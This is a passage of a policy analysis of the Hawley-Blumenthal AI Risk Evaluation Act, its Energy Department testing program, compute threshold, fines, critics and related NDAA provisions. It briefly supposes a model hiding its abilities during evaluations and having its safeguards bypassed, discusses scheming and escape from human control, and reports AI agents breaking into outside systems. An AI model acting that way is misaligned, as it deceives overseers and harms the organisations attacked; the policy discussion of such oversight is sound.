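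The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics. Such AI can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

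This sets a lower standard of ability than usual, because a system only has to match people, and many researchers would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the third characteristic makes danger part of the definition. A system far more capable than any person would not be a superintelligence under the bill if its developer could show that it had no plausible way to get around human control.

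### Duties and fines

A covered developer would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the program needed. The bill mentions the system's code, training data, weights and detailed information about its architecture and training. It also mentions the "interface engine", which is probably a mistake for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting both requirements.

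Violating either duty or the ban on deployment carries a fine of "not less than $1,000,000 per day", with no maximum. The Romney bill would have capped fines for most violations at $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal left out prison as a penalty and did not specify who would impose the fine or how a developer could contest a request for information.

Handing over the weights would probably worry developers most. If the Secretary asked every developer for them, the department would hold copies of the most valuable models from several competing companies, making it an obvious target for foreign spies. The Energy Department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, which is a good reason to choose it. But the bill has no rules of its own on how the department should store the weights, who could use them or when it should delete them. The Secretary would not have to ask for the weights,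 and could instead send testers to work on the developer's own servers.

### The Energy Department's program

The department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would have eight activities:

1. **Testing.** It would offer standardized, classified evaluations to measure the likelihood of adverse incidents.
2. **Red teams.** Experts as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to break each model's safeguards, using techniques at least as strong as those the department expects criminals and spies to use.
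3. **Outside assessment.** Where feasible, independent experts would carry out classified assessments. The department would also arrange "blind" evaluations, presumably ones in which the testers do not know whose model they have.
4. **Reports to developers.** Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found and on safety measures.
5. **Containment.** The program would recommend ways to contain a dangerous model, plan for emergencies and reduce risks.
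6. **Standards.** It would use its data to help shape standards, guidelines and options for regulation.
7. **Advice on superintelligence.** It would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.
8. **Options for the government.** If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization".

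Under the last item, the department would write proposals, and Congress would decide what to do with them. The item would not let the government take over a company.

The first three activities would produce mostly secret results. Secrecy makes sense for a test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, since the questions could help someone build one. It makes less sense for scheming, which researchers outside government study and publish on. Hawley said the bill would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Developers would receive a report and Congress would receive a plan, but the bill does not require the department to publish anything.

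The plan is due within 360 days of the bill becoming law. It would recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including standards, certification and licensing requirements, so the license that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted in 2023 could return as a recommendation from the department. The plan would also cover:

- what the tests had found about behaviors such as self-replication, scheming and AI systems' ability to automate AI development
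- proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing
- ways to keep the rules current as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation
- whether the permanent system needs a new office, a new agency or more money

If the program opened on the 90th day, the department would have only 270 days to hire testers, design the tests, run them and write the plan. The first version would probably be based on a few models and immature tests. The department would have to update the plan at least once a year, so later versions could correct the early ones.

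The program closely resembles the classified testing that Mark Beall had asked the China committee for, and the 2024 Energy Department bill is a precedent for it.

### From training to release

A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The usual formula calculates the approximate number of operations in training by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the weights) and the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training data). Six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to correct the model.

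Take two imaginary models:

- A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It is above the threshold by a fifth.
- A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It is at about a third of the threshold, and the bill would not apply to it.

The smaller one closely resembles a real model. The research institute Epoch AI puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

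Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, close to the estimate of 3 × 10^24 in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). Counting all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times higher. If the imaginary trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters per token, training it would take only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

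Suppose it uses all of them, and that training takes 90 days at a steady pace. Under the bill, its developer's path to release would be roughly this:

1. **Training begins.** Someone who takes steps to start training an advanced system is already a covered developer, so the company should join the program now. But the bill defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and this model will not pass that number until day 75. A company that waited until then could argue that it had owed nothing before. If a court disagreed, the minimum fine for those 75 days would be $75 million.
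2. **The department asks for materials.** It requests the weights and a description of the training data, and the company supplies them.
3. **Testers examine the model.** Red teams find that it sometimes hides its abilities during evaluations, and that a simple trick gets past its safeguards against cyberattacks.
4. **The company receives a report.** The department describes both problems and recommends more safety training and a delay.
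5. **The company releases the model anyway.** It took part and handed over what the department asked for, so it has complied with the bill and owes no fine.

If the company ignores the program and sells access to the model for 100 days, the minimum fine is $1 million per day, or $100 million. It could be higher, because refusing to take part is itself a violation and the company would have been refusing since before the release. The bill also leaves unclear whether a court could fine the company twice for each of the 100 days, once for not taking part and once for deploying, which would raise the minimum for that period to $200 million.

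Either sum would ruin a small company. A company with $10 billion a year in revenue from its model would take in about $27 million a day, and could treat the minimum fine of $1 million a day as a cost of doing business. Because there is no maximum, the deterrent for the largest developers would depend on how far above the minimum a court would go.

### How many models are above the threshold

When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, very few models had exceeded the compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 4.6 × 10^26 operations for Grok-3 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, though it marks the second figure as speculative. It gives no figure for several other leading models because their developers had disclosed too little.

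No exact count exists of the models above the threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of 2026. Sexton wrote in May that experts believed only "a handful" had passed it, but that statement relied on Epoch AI's work from 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of roughly 10 and a high of 80, and the number is probably in that range now. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Outsiders' estimates for newer models are higher. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at around 1.3 × 10^27, or 13 times the threshold.

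These figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that even when Epoch is confident of an estimate, the true number could be three times higher or lower. An outsider who estimated the imaginary model at 1.2 × 10^26 could not rule out 4 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The company would know the true figure, but unlike President Biden's executive order, the bill does not require anyone to report a training run, and only covered developers must answer the Secretary's requests. If a company privately decided that it was below the threshold, the bill would give the department no clear power to check.

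Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. Epoch projects that more than 200 models will exceed the threshold by the start of 2030, which would mean over 50 new ones a year from 2027, or about one a week for the department to test.

Many of those would no longer be at the frontier, and some dangerous models might fall below the threshold. More computation does not always make a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 despite its larger training run, and cites a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had made.

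### Participation, not approval

The bill is less strict than several descriptions of it suggest. It sets no safety criteria or passing score that a model must meet, and the department would not issue a clearance. Nextgov nevertheless called it a "federal approval framework", and reported that a developer could not deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria" and would pay fines for operating without "government clearance". The duty to submit information before deployment covers only systems above the threshold, although FedScoop reported that it applied to "any new tech".

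*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, was more careful, describing a duty to submit product information before deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. This is a fair summary, except that the bill does not require the department to finish its tests before a developer releases a model. A developer that had joined the program and answered every request could argue that it was free to deploy the next day.

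The department might still be able to delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, because a developer with an unanswered request would not be in compliance. The bill limits requests to what is "necessary to carry out the program", but the program is so broad that almost any question about a model would qualify. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish. A Secretary could try to stop a particular model this way, and the developer's only remedy would be to sue. Cruz and other opponents of prior approval therefore had some reason for concern, even though the bill does not provide for approval.

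*Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, similarly concluded that the bill would not let the department regulate developers, but that compulsory disclosure backed by fines would amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme". It said this would certainly grow into active regulation. That is plausible, since the department's required plan would have to recommend licensing and oversight within a year, but it is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law.

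The department's report could also help courts apply Grassley's whistleblower bill. Under that bill, an employee could report a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, but the phrase sets no clear standard. If the department's report recommended specific safeguards, a court could compare the company's response with them.

A year later, in September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go further by giving the government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

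### Models that stay inside the company

Under the Act, a company that lets only its own staff use a model has not deployed it, because the company has not provided access outside its custody. The ban on deployment would therefore not cover the situation that Beall and Representative Nathaniel Moran discussed in June, in which a model helps build its own successor.

The bill handles internal use better than a rule that applied only on release would. The duty to take part in the program does not depend on deployment, so the department could test a model that a company had never released. But the duty applies only to systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". A company that planned to sell the model later would struggle to deny that it was covered, but one that meant to keep the model for its own research could claim that it was not a covered developer. Even if it took part, it could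 keep using the model internally whatever the tests found.

The bill has no exemption for models already on the market, and a company that sells access to a model arguably deploys it anew each day. The duties would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to create the program, so companies could be required to take part in a program that did not exist for up to three months. A court would probably excuse them, but a later starting date would have avoided the question.

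### Later training and modified models

The bill does not specify whether the 10^26 operations include training done after the main run to make a model follow instructions or reason better. Suppose the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. California's SB 53 would cover the model because it expressly adds later training to the original run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the developer could claim that only the main run counts. The department would have the better argument, since the model "was trained using" all of that computation, but the developer might delay the matter in court.

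The bill is also unclear about when a new version of a model counts as a new system. It defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". Read strictly, this would require a company that updates its model every month to submit each version to the department. Under a looser reading, the company could have the first version tested and then release a much more capable successor without further testing. Epoch counts versions built on the same main training run as one model, so the strict reading would require many more tests than its projected totals.

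If another company does the later training, it may also be a covered developer, because the bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. The bill does not define "substantially". If a developer published the weights of the trillion-parameter model, a ten-person startup could adapt it to read medical scans at little cost. The startup might then owe the same duties as the original developer and face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day. A compute threshold normally exempts small companies, but this clause could cover some of them.

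Distillation creates a gap in the other direction. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it picks up many of the larger model's abilities. The bill would not apply to the 400-billion-parameter model even if it learned this way from the trillion-parameter one. New York legislators included a clause for distilled models in the original RAISE Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Secretary could propose a similar clause by rule, but it would need the joint resolution.

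### No money for the program

The bill provides no money. The department would need people who understand frontier models, have security clearances and are willing to work for government pay, as well as enough computing power to run each model many times. The 2024 Energy Department bill would have authorized billions of dollars. Hawley and Blumenthal ask the department only to suggest in its plan whether more funding is necessary, and they do not direct the fines to the program.

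Congress often creates a program in one law and funds it in another, so this is not a fatal flaw. But if Congress passed the bill and then provided little or no money, companies would still have to join the program and answer its requests, while the department might have too few testers to learn much from the models it received.

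## Supporters and opponents of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the same testing program for somewhat different reasons. Hawley presented it mainly as a check on large technology companies. He said in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) that AI corporations were "getting a great deal right now" while individuals and workers were in danger. He also wanted to protect property and individual rights, which he considered central to the Constitution. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference earlier that month, he had argued that the people building AI had too little regard for ordinary people and their work.

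Blumenthal focused more on consumer protection. In the press release from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, he said companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", and he wanted a federal body to examine their models and keep the public informed. He had argued along the same lines in 2023, when he compared AI with cars and medical devices.

In their press release statements, Hawley cited national security, civil liberties and labor protections, and Blumenthal cited infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. Neither mentioned loss of control, although it is first on the bill's list of incidents. Only the description they gave to Axios did. They may have thought that jobs and rights would persuade more people, or they may have cared more about those issues. By September 2026, they were leading with AI agents that had broken into other organizations' systems.

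Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, gave the bill its clearest endorsement. In *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, MacKenzie quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, calling the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails". A researcher at MIRI also praised the bill, but in a personal capacity.

### A license in practice

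*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, described the bill as requiring the Energy Department's approval before deployment. It reported that Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball had helped write the White House's AI Action Plan that year.

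The bill contains no approval step. This is a stronger reply to Reason than to Ball, because a Secretary could still delay a release by repeatedly requesting material. A time limit like the 90 days in the Romney bill would address much of Ball's complaint.

Hawley gave another reply a year later in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

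In August 2026, several other senators asked the administration how it decided that a frontier model was risky enough to restrict. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, argued that clear standards would preserve companies' incentive to build American models and still let the government act quickly. The letter concerned the administration's own restrictions, not the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but it suggests that without a statute, companies may face restrictions whose rules they cannot read. The bill would have helped companies only partly, because it would not limit the administration's other powers.

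### Speed and the race with China

Reason's main economic objection was that developers would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of keeping America ahead, though it did not estimate how much time this would take.

The harm from a delay would depend on its length and whether it accumulates. If testing held back every American release by one month, and the American lead was six months, as Senator Lummis said in May 2025, the lead in released models would fall to five months. It would stay there because each later model would also come out one month late. Companies could meanwhile keep using the unreleased model to develop the next one. The harm would be greater if they had to move many researchers from development to answering the department's requests.

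The ban on deployment would also apply to a Chinese company that sold access to a sufficiently large model in the United States. This would be difficult to enforce, because the department would struggle to make a company in China hand over its weights, and anyone could download a model published abroad. The bill would therefore burden American companies more than Chinese ones, even if the delay was short.

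Carson based his argument for the bill on the industry's own forecasts, saying that if developers are right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. A company that predicts such systems to investors cannot easily tell Congress that a month of testing is disproportionate, although this does not show that testing is inexpensive.

### The weights as a target

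The Foundation for American Innovation published the most detailed criticism of the testing program, *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, in April 2026. The paper addressed a larger draft by Marsha Blackburn that contained the same program, so most of its points also apply to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

The Foundation argued that a frontier model compresses billions of dollars of research into a file that can fit on a thumb drive, and that giving the government a copy creates another place to steal it from. It cited three failures at the Energy Department:

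- Intruders broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014.
- In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, Russian intelligence compromised business networks at the department and at its nuclear weapons agency.
- In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant in Kansas City that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

These are good reasons not to keep weights on the department's ordinary networks, but weaker reasons not to keep them on its classified systems. The SolarWinds example expressly concerns business networks, and the count of 159 intrusions is more than a decade old and does not separate serious ones from minor ones. The Foundation also conceded that AI companies' own security sometimes falls short, so the fair comparison is between having one vulnerable copy of the weights and having two.

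Patrick Coyle, who writes the blog Chemical Facility Security News, pointed out in *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) that the bill also would not stop the department from sharing what it collected, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information, which should cover model weights, but the exemptions would not prevent the department from passing the weights to another agency.

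The best reply to both concerns is that the department could test a model on the developer's own computers. But the bill permits this without requiring it, and a developer worried about theft would want a requirement. Hawley and Blumenthal could have added one without weakening the tests.

### Why not CAISI?

The Foundation accepted that the government needs to be able to evaluate frontier models. It thought CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, should evaluate them because it already had relationships with developers and the national laboratories. It argued that building a second program at the Energy Department in 90 days, with no new money, would be an "unfunded mandate".

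The Foundation was right about funding, and the sponsors' only good answer is that Congress could provide money later. The arguments about the choice of agency are more even. Biometric Update noted that the Energy Department has deep expertise in high-performance computing and national security research, but expected civil liberties advocates and companies to question why an energy agency should do the job instead of a new independent commission.

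The larger disagreement is about whether testing should be mandatory. The Foundation wrote that the creation of CAISI had "settled" the debate in favor of voluntary testing, and it called that a "healthy equilibrium". But Congress had not settled the debate. The executive branch created CAISI and could abolish it, and developers could decline to take part. Because CAISI depends on companies' cooperation, it also has a reason not to upset them. Its good relations with some developers do not address concerns about one that refuses or withdraws.

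Congress could give CAISI compulsory powers instead of creating a second program. This would address the complaint about duplication, but not the Foundation's objection to mandatory testing.

### The threshold and the word "nationalization"

Biometric Update predicted that the threshold of 10^26 operations would be another point of conflict because it would become outdated as training methods improved. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued more generally in comments on a California report that a threshold may come to include large systems that have proved manageable, miss smaller ones that are dangerous, or both. It said smaller systems can be dangerous because of distillation or because they use more computation when answering.

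Biometric Update saw the Secretary's power to propose a new definition as an answer to the concern that the threshold could go out of date. This is only a partial answer, because Congress would have to approve the change. A better reply is that the department would tell Congress in its yearly plan when the threshold was out of date, though Congress could ignore the warning.

Reason called the bill's mention of "potential nationalization" ominous, and the Foundation listed it among provisions that would do "incalculable harm" to American AI. Investors could put less money into a company that the government might take over, but neither critic produced evidence that they would. Under the clause, the department would only have to draft options, and only if superintelligence seemed likely.

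Supporters saw the word "nationalization" as a point in the bill's favor. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed it as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously. But the sponsors could have dropped the word with little effect, because the same clause lets the department propose "other strategic measures", which would include nationalization.

### Too weak to stop anything

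The MIRI post also contains the main criticism from people who want stronger rules. Its author thought the bill looked "great" overall but would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence. It had two large gaps:

- **Models inside companies.** Developers would not have to disclose anything before training begins or before they use a model internally. A superintelligent system could be dangerous at either stage.
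- **Other countries.** The bill covers domestic developers' activity but does not ask the department to plan for superintelligence built abroad. The author wanted the permanent framework to include international agreements and ways to verify them.

The first criticism is slightly too strong, because the duty to join the program would apply even before a model is released. But developers would not have to report training runs, so in practice the department might learn of a model only when its developer chose to disclose it.

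Daniel Ho of Stanford University raised another limit of any testing law. He said in Biometric Update that testing before deployment is important "but it is not enough", because some problems appear only in use. He also wanted developers to report harmful incidents after release. The bill has no standing system for such reports.

The most basic complaint is that no test result would block a release. The sponsors answer this in the bill's stated purpose, which is to collect evidence before Congress writes permanent rules. MIRI's author accepted this and valued the bill as a "proof-of-concept" and a precedent for imposing even small burdens on developers. Like MIRI's author, Coyle expected disclosure to lead to active regulation, but saw this as a reason for concern.

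If the department reported after 360 days and Congress then took two years to legislate, the country would not have binding rules until almost three years after the bill became law. Someone who expected superintelligence within that period could reasonably think the bill too slow and still prefer it to nothing.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, two months before the bill. The plan aimed mainly to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", speed up permits for data centers and expand the energy supply. It also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation", Roll Call reported.

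The plan acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It directed CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for these risks in partnership with their developers, and recommended research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

The administration and the bill's sponsors therefore agreed that federal experts should test frontier models, but not on who should run the tests or what else they should cover. The administration's plan focused on testing for weapons and hacking risks rather than for models that deceive their developers. The main difference was that a company could refuse the White House's tests without paying a fine.

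### Industry lobbying and campaign money

AI companies and investors had a great deal of money to spend on opposing regulation, but little of their public criticism was about this bill. Industry representatives criticized a plan by Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, to pay for worker retraining with contributions from AI companies. In October 2025, Roll Call quoted Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, complaining about "new regulatory roadblocks" in the plan. An anonymous industry lobbyist called it "hostile". Kelly's plan also raised the possibility of government testing before release, so Bos would probably have disliked the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but she did not discuss it.

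Some developers were open to federal rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them. Biometric Update noted that this was not an endorsement of the bill.

Campaign money was a more general threat. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced a network of political committees called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light national rules and opposes some who want stricter ones. Meta set up its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which instead backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

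There is no sign that any of these groups spent money specifically on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. They may not have needed to, because the Commerce Committee ignored the bill and it posed little threat. Still, a senator deciding whether to cosponsor it would have known that a well-funded group might oppose them at the next election.

### One new cosponsor and a larger draft

The bill went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee, on which neither sponsor sat. For almost six months Blumenthal was the only cosponsor.

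Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her seat on the Commerce Committee and her position as a subcommittee chair might provide enough influence to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June, Legisletter listed two cosponsors, Blumenthal and Blackburn, and Blackburn was still the only one of the committee's 28 members to have signed on. No House member appears to have introduced a companion bill.

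Blackburn also included the testing program in her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she released that same week. The nearly 300-page draft would set national rules on child safety, copyright, political bias and many other subjects. She presented it as a way to carry out Trump's call for a single federal rulebook, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law, so the complaint about duplication applies more strongly to it than to the original bill.

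Inclusion in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act brought the program allies it would not have attracted alone. In April Blackburn's office collected 23 supportive statements in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from songwriters, film studios, family groups and the conservative activist Mike Davis, who had fought the moratorium on state laws. Only two mentioned the testing of advanced models, one from the Alliance for Secure AI and one from the AI Policy Network, where Mark Beall worked. In the second, the network's director, Daniel Colson, praised the provisions on loss of control.

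The list is therefore poor evidence of support for mandatory testing, because a songwriters' association that likes the copyright rules has not taken a position on frontier models. The larger draft also drew new opposition to the program. The Foundation objected to the draft's copyright rules as strongly as to the testing, and saw significant tension between the draft and the White House's March 2026 framework.

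### The letter of September 2026

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Hawley and Blumenthal took the opportunity to ask congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do to the country's computer systems, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

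The leaders do not seem to have answered the letter in public, but they all talked about AI legislation that week:

- **John Thune**, the Senate majority leader, was the most receptive. He said that "Guardrails there make sense to me" for frontier models, but he wanted a "light touch" and thought that some people always described the worst case, according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. He was working on his own bill with Amy Klobuchar and Cruz.
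- **Mike Johnson**, the House speaker, said that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He feared that a moratorium on development would cost America its edge over China.
- **Donald Trump** called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. The only guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was a strong and smart president, and the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies.

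Johnson's objection does not apply to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would not stop anyone from developing a model, but his confidence in self-regulation directly conflicts with it. Trump's position would leave testing to whoever is president, and a successor could end it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order. Hawley hoped to prevent this by making the program outlast any one administration.

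Thune's answer mattered most because he controlled the Senate's schedule. He agreed with the sponsors that frontier AI carries serious risks, but he had a competing bill and no reason to give theirs floor time. His deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, told Roll Call that he did not see a solution ready for a vote. Cruz said the Commerce Committee was working toward a possible markup on AI and that the question was whether the two parties could agree. The House was about to leave for six weeks.

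### The coalition letter

On September 16, the day after the press reported the senators' letter, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. They wrote that catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems were substantial and that existential risks were plausible (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The organizations included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as individuals.

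They did not name the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Set against their three main demands, it does fairly well on two:

1. **Binding standards.** The signers wanted the government, not companies, to set enforceable safety standards. The bill would only have the Energy Department recommend some.
2. **Mandatory independent evaluation.** They wanted outsiders to examine models before companies use them internally as well as before release. The bill makes testing compulsory, but does not require the department to finish before either.
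3. **State laws.** They wanted Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. The bill would leave state laws alone.

ARI endorsed the bill in 2025 as a way to create transparency. A year later, ARI and the other signers wrote that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding standards. Some of the bill's natural supporters now wanted more than it offered, though the bill itself had not changed.

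### From testing to liability

By late September, Congress was unlikely to act on AI safety before the November elections. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing concerned the cost of electricity for data centers.

Hawley had already turned to other measures. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that he wrote to Sam Altman with 16 questions about OpenAI's part in the July attack on Hugging Face and called the company's conduct "reckless". On September 30 he chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents, where he promoted a forthcoming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. The hearing was not on the testing bill, which only the Commerce Committee could mark up. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) observed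 that his call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released an AI safety framework that included a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She had told the Senate in September that the country needed independent testing and strong federal standards. She put forward her own principles rather than joining the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

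In December 2026 the bill was still in committee and had not had a hearing or a markup. It will lapse when the Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it for the next Congress to consider it.

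## Two provisions that became law in the defense bill

On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the defense bill (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. Two of its sections grew out of proposals on advanced AI. Section 1535 requires the Defense Department to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for systems up to and including artificial general intelligence (AGI). Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, to write guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign governments.

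The House passed its version of the defense bill 231–196 in September and the Senate passed its own 77–20 in October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated a single text, which they released on December 8. The House approved it 312–112 and the Senate 77–20. MeriTalk reported that the negotiators left out the preemption of state AI laws that Trump wanted. They did much of the bargaining in private, so we can see how the two AI proposals changed but usually not who asked for the changes.

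### Rounds's committee on AGI

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced S. 2604 on July 31, 2025. The bill would have created an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee in the Defense Department. U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025) defines AGI as systems that could equal or surpass human intelligence in most kinds of mental work. The printed bill names no other sponsor, but AIP's bill tracker, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025), lists one Democratic cosponsor.

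The membership barely changed between the bill and the law. The department's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add others, but neither text reserves a seat for an AI safety researcher or for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office.

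The committee's work changed more. Rounds gave it five tasks, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives it six:

1. **Policy.** The committee must write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks. This task is new.
2. **Forecasting.** It must forecast how AI could develop into AGI over several time horizons. Rounds had asked about the "current trajectory". Both texts list frontier models, AI agents, new kinds of chips and infrastructure.
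3. **Rivals.** Rounds wanted an assessment of adversaries' progress toward AGI. The law covers all their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. **Effects on the military.** Rounds asked about the military applications and implications of AGI. The law asks what would happen if the department put advanced or general-purpose AI into its networks, and how this would affect future commanders.
5. **Strategy.** Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, with "ethical and policy guardrails". The law wants one for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight" of advanced or general-purpose AI.
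6. **Threats.** The committee must study how adversaries could use advanced AI and propose defenses. This is close to Rounds's version.

Two of the six tasks in the law include the word "risk", which does not appear in Rounds's bill. The law also drops his suggestion that the department consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees to pay for adopting AGI. It calls only for an estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure the department would need for AI.

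Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* explains that section 1535 of the final text combined ideas from section 1626 of the Senate's defense bill and section 235 of the House's. The group, which also backed the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, took credit for helping to shape both.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, had proposed a provision with the same title as section 235. It would have prepared the department to "fully harness the transformative potential" of advanced AI and to study competition with China, according to U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025).

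### What the change of name altered

The law calls the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. It drops "artificial general intelligence" from the title and removes the definition, but four of the six tasks still use the term. DefenseScoop also still used it in the headline *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*.

One advantage of the broader name is that the committee must also plan for advanced systems that fall short of AGI, so an official who thinks AGI is decades away, or impossible, cannot use that opinion as a reason to do nothing. But without a definition, the committee must decide for itself what counts as AGI. Kraus (2026) noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the defense bill had included the definition from Rounds's bill.

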